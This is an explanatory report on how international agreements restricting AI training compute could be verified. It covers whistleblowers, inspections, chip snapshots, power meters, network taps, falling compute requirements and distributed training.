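A covert project needs engineers and researchers, as well as people to put up the building, install the electrical transformers, deliver the servers and pay the bills. Any of them may talk, some without realising that the information matters. One of Epoch's sources on Meta's Hyperion data centre was a construction company that had described its part in the work. Banks and recruiters may also notice the payments and job changes when a project rents chips or hires specialists.

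*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests that human sources could do more than satellites to verify an agreement. It describes six ways to check compliance, each of which could in principle work on its own. Three use technology in or near the chips, and the other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement. Much of the technology still needs development, but governments could start a whistleblower programme with relatively little preparation.

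They are less sure how well such a programme would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Suppose that each of 100 insiders has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project each year, independently of the others. Over three years, the chance that at least one reports it is 95 per cent. With only ten insiders it is 26 per cent, and it is also 26 per cent with 100 insiders who are each a tenth as likely to talk. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores that real colleagues influence one another and that a report has to reach someone who believes it. But it shows why a large commercial project would struggle to keep its secret and a small, carefully chosen team might succeed.

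Rewards might persuade more people to come forward. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme as a model. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that the government collects from their tips, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A foreign state that breaks a treaty may never pay a fine, so an international programme would need another source of money. Scher also proposes offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which could matter more than money to someone who risks prison.

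Existing law mainly protects people who report on companies. California's SB 53 covers employees of frontier developers who reasonably believe their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would strengthen protection for people who report security weaknesses, illegal conduct or dangers to public safety and national security. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the Institute for Progress still listed it as pending in the second half of 2026.

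These laws help most when the authorities already know about the company. An engineer in a secret state programme cannot use them, because the state that runs the project also decides whether reporting it is a crime. The engineer would have to contact a foreign government or an international body instead, at great personal risk.

### Intelligence services and inspections

Intelligence agencies can look for such people instead of waiting for them. Scher distinguishes between watching organisations that already look suspicious and searching for projects that nobody knows about. To watch a suspicious organisation, an agency can intercept communications, follow payments for chips, and question people close to the staff. To find an unknown project, it first has to work out who could start one and might want to.

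Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace and research needs relatively few of them. Scher still considers intelligence and whistleblowers the most effective ways to find covert projects. Investigators could also use public sources to find careless rule-breakers, especially people who continue their research for ideological reasons and publish the results. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reads scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work.

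The Institute for Progress wants US agencies to watch more closely where foreign competitors keep large quantities of compute and what they use it for. The agencies would combine human sources and intercepted communications with satellite and infrared images and records of chip sales. The Institute compares this to tracking nuclear material. It thinks agencies would have an especially large role if governments reached an agreement before the technology for checking chips was ready. It also recommends a joint organisation to study Chinese technology, so that analysts who study the same companies can share information.

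Governments can gather intelligence without another country's consent, but they may find it difficult to use as proof. Baker and colleagues point out that other countries cannot easily check the intelligence, and that the country under suspicion will regard the spying as hostile. Arms control treaties have partly solved this problem. From SALT I in 1972 to New START, agreements between Washington and Moscow allowed each side to monitor the other with its own technical means, such as satellites, and forbade interference with that monitoring. An AI agreement could include a similar clause.

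Inspectors eventually have to enter a suspected site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher suggests the same for AI, perhaps with a warrant from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. However, no member has ever used the convention's procedure. States may hesitate to accuse another government on uncertain evidence, or fear that it will retaliate with requests of its own. Members of an AI agreement could easily be just as reluctant.

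### Monitoring researchers

Scher, who also worked on the proposed superintelligence treaty, focuses mainly on a stricter rule that bans research into better AI methods as well as large training runs. Such research can need very little hardware. About half of the methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, according to a 2025 study that Scher cites. No known technique can reliably find clusters that small.

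A covert team with eight chips could generate many ideas unnoticed, but it would need a larger and more visible cluster to find out which ones were useful at the frontier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at scale.

If inspectors cannot find the chips, they can try to keep track of researchers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, though the figure could be as low as several thousand or as high as tens of millions, depending on who is counted. The paper lists 28 possible measures. For declared organisations, these include resident auditors, AI programs that check code for forbidden research, and monitoring software on employees' work computers. There is a precedent for resident auditors in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which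 has kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. For covert projects, the measures include interviews with researchers and officials, lie detectors, and sting operations in which undercover agents offer to sell chips or recruit staff.

The evidence for these measures is uneven. The CIA and the National Security Agency use polygraphs on all their staff, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher would treat a suspicious result only as a reason to investigate further. Interviews are simpler, but they fail if the person lies well. A written statement from several employees that no forbidden research is taking place is easy to obtain, but it would do little to deter someone determined to cheat.

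A legal ban might discourage more research than inspectors would detect. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most companies and investors obey the law and few researchers would risk prison. Scher calls this estimate speculative. It is also a poor guide to what states would do, and the people who carried on would probably be the most committed and careful.

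Human sources will become less useful if AI systems take over the research. The Institute for Progress reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted full automation by 2028, although it considers this uncertain. A covert project with copies of a capable model would still need chips, but it would need far fewer researchers who might resign, confess or ask for asylum. Scher therefore regards secret data centres as the hardest problem for any agreement that restricts research.

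### The cost to privacy

Satellite images of industrial buildings intrude very little on private life. Electricity records reveal more, particularly if investigators look for loads as small as 100 kilowatts and have to examine millions of ordinary businesses. Monitoring researchers is more intrusive still. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers to suppress political opponents or legitimate research, and that inspectors with access to a developer's computers could leak its secrets. Whistleblower programmes carry less of this risk because they collect information only from people who volunteer it.

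Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and would require more than one party to approve any enforcement action. This limit would spare universities, small companies and individuals from surveillance, but it would also leave out the small experiments that Scher wants to restrict. Automated checks could reduce this conflict between privacy and oversight by reporting only suspected violations to a human inspector. Someone would still have to decide what counts as suspicious, and wrongly flagged researchers would need a way to challenge the result.

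## Checking what a known data centre is used for

A government that knows where a data centre is must still find out what the chips inside are doing. Koonin's comparison between a data centre that trains a language model and one that forecasts the weather partly holds even inside the building. Shavit (2023) concedes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that there is no simple way to tell whether an AI chip is training a model or doing other heavy calculations, such as climate modelling. Even if inspectors knew that a site was training models, they might not be able to tell from the hardware whether a model was dangerous, because harmless and dangerous models may differ only in code and data.

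An inspector with access can ask the operator to explain how the chips' time was used, then test that explanation. A real weather service can show its forecasts, and rerunning its programs should produce much the same results. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking whether the explanation is plausible. For example, if a major AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations, an inspector would have good reason to ask why. The results of cryptocurrency mining quickly prove that the work took place. There is no similarly quick proof for AI training, so most proposals rely on records made while the chips are running.

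### Snapshots, transcripts and partial re-runs

Shavit's scheme is for a government or treaty body that wants to know whether anyone has used many chips for a forbidden training run. It has six steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it briefly and copies the portion of the model's weights in its memory. The operator stores the copy. The chip records a hash, a short code computed from the copy that changes if anyone alters the copy.
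2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The inspector receives only hashes of the transcript, which commit the developer to its contents without revealing them.
3. The inspector picks chips at random from a registry, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the recorded hashes.
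4. For each hash, the developer has to identify the training run that produced it and supply the matching transcript.
5. The inspector repeats a few short stretches of that run. Each starts from one saved copy of the weights and should end close to the next.
6. If the transcript passes, the inspector uses it to check whether the run obeyed the rule, for example on total compute, training data or test scores.

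The weights work as a fingerprint because they depend on everything that happened earlier in the run. A developer would find it very hard to invent a different history that ends in the same billions of numbers. The match in step 5 can only be approximate, because small hardware errors cause even identical runs to produce different weights.

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip, because one chip from a forbidden run is enough. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses 3,800 of them for 30 days, which at full speed would give a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of the 3,800 will have recorded at least one by the end. A chip picked at random from the whole stock then has a 3.6 per cent chance of holding evidence, so for *n* inspected chips:

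chance of missing the run = (1 − 0.036)ⁿ

The chance of missing a run that breaks the legal limit falls below 10 per cent when inspectors check 63 chips a month, or about 770 a year. A run 13 times as large would occupy so many more chips that checking about 60 a year would be enough. These odds apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit is not evidence of a violation.

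Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to catch a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. If the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that takes 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The world now has the computing power of roughly 40 million H100s, a third more than Shavit assumed, so about 310 inspectors would be needed. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the proposed superintelligence treaty, would require about ten times that number.

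The number of inspectors is therefore manageable, but the re-runs in step 5 are an unsolved problem. They build on proof of learning, a technique that lets developers prove they trained a model. Other researchers have found ways to forge its records, and a state might spend more on a forgery than the original training run cost. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before a run begins, but it is not obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, where much of the data does not exist until the model has attempted its tasks.

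Koonin's comparison also poses a problem here. Because the chip's software cannot reliably recognise training, Shavit would exempt some chips from the snapshots so that they could do other work. The scheme could then show only that no forbidden run took place on the chips the operator had submitted to it. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features.

### Declared and undeclared work

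Baker and colleagues extend the problem from training models to running them. Their working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews but has not been through peer review, lists four things that inspectors must establish:

- the declared work took place as the operator described it;
- the declared work obeys the rule;
- the declared chips did no other large-scale work;
- the operator has no large undeclared stock of chips.

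Inspectors can repeat a sample of the declared work to show that the declaration is true, and test the resulting model to show whether it obeys the rule. Neither check rules out additional work on the same chips. To detect that, inspectors need to know roughly how much work the chips did in total, so that they can compare it with the declared work. To find undeclared chips, they need registries and searches. An operator who wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these four checks is weakest, so strong evidence from one does not make up for weak evidence from another.

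Each of the paper's six methods, which it calls layers, would cover all four points if fully developed:

| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The most complete record of what the chip did | Operators may be able to defeat them, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips or servers, to compare with the declared work | Full coverage requires redesigned hardware |
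| Physical sensors, with re-runs | An estimate of total work that does not rely on the operator's chips | Imprecise, and re-runs need computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff, with no new technology | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence that may not require the operator's consent | Hostile, and hard for other countries to check |

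The layers also protect one another. Defeating the security features in thousands of chips requires engineers to find a flaw and technicians to exploit it, and any of them might reveal the plan. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, not counting the people who build and maintain the data centres.

### Reports from the chips themselves

Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which lets the owner of a model and the owner of a test run them together without seeing each other's secrets. The chip then signs a certificate identifying the program that produced the result. Companies including Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit, to run safety tests in confidence.

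Checking how a data centre is used would require certificates for everything its chips do, because the operator could otherwise certify only the innocent jobs. Baker and colleagues outline how this might work, but it remains difficult to identify weights and data that an operator has disguised. A more forceful design would prevent chips from running without a valid licence. Hidden chips would then be of little use, but the licence issuer could shut down a rival's data centres unless other parties also had to approve.

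Current chip security gives little reason to trust that chips could resist an attack by a state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's chip security technologies, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

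Engineers could instead attach a separate secure processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising because it could work with chips already in use.

### Watching or limiting the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that hashes and timestamps all data entering or leaving a data centre. On request, the operator would have to show that the declared work matches these hashes. Traffic that the declared work did not explain would suggest that the chips had also done something else.

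The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes tapping the connections into and out of groups of a few hundred chips. When a group runs a finished model, the heaviest traffic stays inside the group, and the tap mainly records questions, answers and files. Training involves constant exchanges among many more chips, so inspectors would have to either treat the entire cluster as one group, which would reveal less about what happens inside, or tap its fastest internal connections, which is much harder.

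Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler option for sites whose operators say they only run finished models. The operator would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry text answers but not the large updates that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors would have to check the wiring regularly but would not need to see any code. The arrangement would probably require only minor changes to existing technology, though the owner would have to give up using those chips for large training runs.

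### How much a power meter can miss

Power meters appeal to inspectors because every calculation uses electricity and the meter does not depend on anything inside the operator's chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work could nevertheless go unnoticed. They assumed that the inspector has a perfect meter, knows that the declared work really took place, and knows which number format it used. The operator controls everything else. The energy that the meter records is the sum of three parts:

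total energy = energy for declared work + energy for undeclared work + overhead

The inspector sees only the total power draw, and undeclared work may not stand out in it because the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data and the state of the chip. On Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, the researchers measured a 25-fold range across all the conditions they tried and a twofold range within a single format. The overhead also varied, from 63 to 96 watts. An honest operator could therefore draw more or less power for the same declared work, and the inspector has to allow for that.

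Kimpson and colleagues express the gap as a share of the operations the machine could perform at full speed in the declared format. A meter alone cannot rule out undeclared work of up to 1.16 times that capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because some formats allow more operations per second than the declared one. It is a cautious upper limit, since it sets every uncertain quantity to its worst value at once. In an experiment, the researchers fitted in undeclared work worth 0.41 of capacity without raising total energy use above what honest work could explain. Under these assumptions, the real gap is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. If the declared work fully occupies the machine, the gap is zero because no time is left for other work.

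More information narrows the upper limit. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Largest possible gap, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Declared work took place, in a known number format | 1.16 |
| Inspector re-runs the declared work and knows the chip's operating conditions | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work uses at least as much energy per operation as the language-model workloads tested | 0.071 |
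| The chip was already loaded and working, so its overhead could not have been at the lowest level | 0.059 |

The improvement to 0.34 depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which inspectors cannot currently observe reliably. Without it, re-running the work leaves the limit at about 1. An antenna beside the chips might pick up the clock speed, but the study did not test one. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the operator would do. If the undeclared work used the 16-bit format typical of training, the limit would be 0.66 with the meter alone and 0.23 with re-runs.

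These figures come from individual A100s, using each chip's own energy counter. A meter on a building's power supply would also measure cooling and other equipment, which would widen the gap, and nobody has yet worked out the limit for many chips together. Even the lowest figure, 0.059, would leave room for about 88,500 H100-equivalents of work if it applied to Colossus 2. That is close to the largest site that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might hide, so a small percentage error at a very large declared site can matter as much as a secret data centre.

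Changes in a chip's power use over time may also help show what kind of work it is doing. Kimpson and colleagues leave this question open, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines it using the electric current supplied to the chips. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would find it difficult to tell training from other work this way if a state were trying to deceive them. It might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could record how each kind of job normally behaves.

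### Visits, cameras and cloud customers

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Cameras partly fill that gap. Data centres already use them for security, and the IAEA has tamper-evident ones. A camera can help guard the chips and show whether anyone has tampered with a network tap, but it cannot show what the chips are calculating. Baker and colleagues therefore treat cameras as a supplement to the six layers. They also suggest that inspectors visit during construction to check for hidden rooms.

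*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspection as relatively established and intrusive mainly during setup. The paper treats the location of the chips, the identity of the user and the purpose of the work as separate things to verify. This distinction matters most in the cloud, where one company owns the chips and another decides what to run on them.

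A cloud company can learn little from its usage records about a customer who gives a false name. If it had to verify its customers' identities, as banks do, its record of an order from a developer with Koonin's credit card and cloud account would include a real name.

Checking a customer's identity does not show what the customer is computing, and the verified name may belong to a front company, as in the Supermicro smuggling case. A customer could also split an order among several providers, so that it would look unusual only if a regulator combined their records. Identity checks are therefore most useful against developers with a reputation or assets to lose, and would do little to stop a state that owned the cloud company.

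When a violation is discovered, investigators have to decide whether to blame the customer, the cloud company or the host government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, since they should usually notice before a foreign inspector does. Failure to report a violation would count as a sign that they were involved.

### What is ready and what is not

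Apart from visits and cameras, confidential computing is the method closest to being usable, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against the most capable states.

Other methods have reached the experimental stage. Researchers have measured the power use of individual chips and have repeated parts of training runs. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is comparing different kinds of network tap, an ordinary product that stock exchanges and telephone companies already use. Nobody has shown that these methods work together in a data centre whose owner is trying to defeat them.

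Shavit's complete scheme, the gateway that hashes all traffic, and chips that certify all their work are still proposals. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they had reviewed needed years of research. They thought one version of the secure add-on processor could be designed and tested in less than two years, after which it would still have to be fitted to existing chips. The working draft on network taps gives installation within weeks or months, using existing components, as a design goal rather than a forecast.

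Manufacturing and installation would also take time. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise measurements may require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which means millions of devices. One per server rack would be much cheaper but would have a larger margin of error.

### Protecting commercial and military secrets

An inspector with full access to a data centre could steal the model's weights, training data and code, which a rival could use to build a better model. A government would also worry about revealing what its armed forces use AI for, so it might accept an inspector who counts chips but refuse one who wants to read their memory.

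Shavit proposes putting the developer's data into a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides have checked and that have no outside connection. The inspector would learn only whether the transcript was genuine and whether the run obeyed the rules. But it is very hard to build computers that two rival states both trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

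The draft therefore lets each side use its own equipment. Network taps would send the inspecting state only hashes. When the inspecting state challenged some of these, the operator would supply the original data to computers inside the data centre, some trusted by the operator and some by the inspecting state. Both sets would repeat the work separately, and a result would leave the building only if their results matched. The operator could monitor everything the inspecting state's equipment sent out. The draft's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

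Hardware faults and software errors could cause a mismatch even if no one had cheated. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but operators would have less to fear from cheating if inspectors readily accepted technical excuses. The two sides would need to test the system together to learn how often innocent errors occur, and agree beforehand on how to investigate any mismatches that such errors don't explain.

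States have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine missiles chosen at random, because its own inspectors could do the same in the United States. Inspecting a data centre carries a greater risk of theft than inspecting a missile, because an inspector could leave with a copy of a model's weights.

The risk of theft justifies limiting what inspectors see, but not refusing every check. Counting chips, filming the doors and restricting the network reveal little about a model. More detailed checks could detect smaller amounts of undeclared work, but they put more secrets at risk if the protections fail. Companies under domestic regulation can rely on courts and confidentiality rules to punish leaks, so they have less reason to wait for perfect technology before accepting checks. Rival states have no such recourse, and military data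 centres will probably be the last places they open. If an agreement exempted those sites, a government could move a forbidden project into one of them without hiding the building.

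## Falling compute needs and training spread over many sites

Every method of control described so far works better on a large cluster than on a small one. How much that matters depends on what a small cluster can achieve, which changes every year as developers find ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Developers are also learning to divide one training run among distant sites.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

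Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Researchers usually measure it by tracking how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ the year after.

In an early study of image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet, a landmark program from 2012, with 1/44 of the original compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Most estimates of this rate for language models are higher, and they disagree partly because they measure different things.

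The standard estimate that required compute falls by a factor of about 3 a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The paper covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly fall by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3.

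Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 times a year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, *C*, and assumed that it depends on training compute, *F*, as follows:

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year and *k* averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

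The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from only three generations of Meta's Llama models. The first two imply yearly gains of about 5 and 4 times, but the third implies 20 times. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 (no gain) to 50. The researchers distrust the third generation's figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

The highest estimates of how fast compute needs fall concern catching up with capabilities that somebody has already reached. They come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff drafted the proposed superintelligence treaty. For each capability level, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average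 of the lines. These figures cover 2023 to 2025 and include some of the training that follows pre-training.

Most covert projects would be trying to catch up, so this measure is the most relevant to them. It is also the noisiest, because each line passes through only a handful of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that one line implies a 30,000-fold fall in compute needs in a single year. It also notes that GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that pair implies a gain of more than 200 million times a year. MIRI expected a 20-fold gain over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

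The Epoch essay, whose author worked on some of the earlier estimates, gives a rough estimate of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. All the estimates share some problems. Developers tune their models to do well on the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is, but they publish little about the later phases of training, where methods have recently changed most. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, and correcting for this could make its rate of growth up to nine times slower. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several times a year".

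### When a hidden cluster could reach today's threshold

Suppose the owner of a hidden cluster can carry out a run of a certain size today. If efficiency rises by the same factor every year, the same run will produce what a larger and larger run would produce now. The time until it matches a run at today's threshold is:

years = ln(threshold ÷ hidden compute) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

A cluster of 1,000 H100s is far too small for satellites to find reliably. Running for a year at 40 per cent of peak speed, it performs about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an eighth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a year-long run on this cluster could match what 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today after about 1.9 years (ln 8 / ln 3). The table covers other rates and cluster sizes.

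| Hidden cluster, running for a year | Compute | Years at 3 times | Years at 6 times | Years at 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 100 H100s | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 H100s | 2 × 10²³ | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it assumes a constant yearly gain and nobody knows whether the gain will stay constant. It gives the date when the training run could start, and the run takes another year. With a yearly gain of 3 times, the 1,000-chip cluster would therefore finish its model in almost three years. If the project had to keep half its chips for experiments, it would need another seven or eight months.

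The formula also assumes that the hidden team is as skilled as everyone else, but developers vary widely. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Some major developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small ones. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. A covert team a tenth as efficient as the rest of the field would need another 2.1 years if efficiency improved 3 times a year, or another ten months if it improved 16 times a year.

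Mertens and colleagues also separate progress shared across the field from techniques particular to one company. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a factor of roughly 3 or 4 a year. A project relying only on common knowledge might progress at a similar rate. To do much better, it would need a leading company's methods or a finished model to learn from.

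### A fixed danger and a moving frontier

The crossing time matters most in the case Heim and colleagues describe, where any model above a fixed level of capability is dangerous and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this divides the cost of a given capability by 4.5 each year. A capability that requires $105 million to $210 million of rented compute today would require about $1 million to $2 million in three years, which many groups could afford.

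The comparison is quite different if what matters is having the best model, because better methods help large clusters too and so do not narrow their lead. The frontier run extrapolated earlier for mid-2026, 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is 200 times what a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s can do in a year. If the largest training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, a rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives, the frontier run will be 1,000 times as large as the hidden run a year later.

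Compute is growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so the frontier advances as if its compute were growing 15-fold a year. At that rate, the hidden cluster would be about two years behind the frontier now and would fall a further seven months behind every year. A state could not expect to overtake its rivals with such a covert project, but a group that wanted one particular dangerous capability would only have to wait for efficiency to improve.

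Work by Mertens and colleagues supports this distinction. Among the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance, and the compute behind the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period. But the compute that a major developer needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on a test of expert knowledge fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. The 50-fold fall began at about 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the higher legal threshold, and may not predict what happens at larger scales.

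Some evidence suggests that small clusters gain less from new methods than large ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. If most improvements behave like this, a regulator who keeps clusters small also limits how much they gain from methods developed elsewhere.

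That extrapolation covers five powers of ten beyond the experiments, so it could easily be wrong. The 2024 study behind the figure of 3 times also looked for such an effect in its own data and found it negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the evidence for scale-dependence strong but offers another explanation for it. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were making their runs larger. A cap on the size of training runs would give developers more reason to look for methods that suit small ones, so past progress would understate what small clusters could do.

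### What lower thresholds cost

Governments that want to keep a fixed capability out of reach have to lower the compute threshold as methods improve. Otherwise, Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, a dangerous model could come from a permitted run at a monitored site or from a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. If training efficiency improves 3 times a year, the threshold would have to fall tenfold about every two years. If it improves 16 times a year, the same tenfold cut would be needed every ten months.

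Four of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set a limit on training compute. These are the superintelligence treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. The next table shows each limit, how many H100s could reach it in a year, and how many data centres worldwide are at least that large, according to the 2023 estimate mentioned earlier.

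| Proposal | Training banned above | H100s that reach the limit in a year | Data centres of at least that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | About 10,000 to 30,000 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | Fewer than 1,325 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | Fewer than 1,325 |

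A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would correspond to 8,000 H100s and would mean checking between 335 and 1,325 data centres, or slightly more. Lowering it to 10²⁴ would mean checking roughly 20 to 30 times as many. Most of these data centres contain few or no AI chips, but inspectors have to confirm that, and the count excludes buildings not labelled as data centres. If compute needs fall by a factor of 3 each year, governments would have about four years to expand their monitoring to the larger group, or less than two years if they fall by a factor of 16.

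Besides capping total compute, *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ operations a second, about 10,000 H100s at peak speed. A cluster of that size would take years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP cap, so the speed limit is in practice the stricter of the two. *Keep the Future Human* would allow clusters ten times as fast, which could reach its compute limit within a year. Both proposals would require a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The superintelligence treaty would require monitoring of runs from 10²² FLOP upwards.

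The treaty starts with low limits partly to leave room for later progress. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that the amount of supervised compute must either grow over time or be large from the start. However, a low limit places many harmless users under supervision years before their chips could produce anything dangerous. Barnett thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

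### Training in many places at once

Developers have strong practical reasons to train a model in one place. A large model does not fit in the memory of a single chip, so they split it across many, and they usually train several copies of the model on different parts of the data. After each step, the copies exchange their proposed adjustments to the weights, average them, and start the next step from identical weights. A large run repeats this many thousands of times, and every chip has to wait for the slowest exchange.

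*Agora* (2026) lists three conditions for training this way. The connections must be very fast and have a known layout, the chips must be the same kind, and one operator must own a stable stock of hardware that rarely fails. Scattered sites linked by ordinary internet connections meet none of these conditions.

Low-communication methods relax the first condition. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sending the others the changes to its weights. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a later version in his newsletter, *Import AI 398*. In this version, the sites share the changes a portion at a time, keep training during the transfer, and round the numbers heavily before sending them. This cut the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold with almost no loss of quality. The largest models in the real tests had 4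 billion parameters, and the results for larger ones came from simulations.

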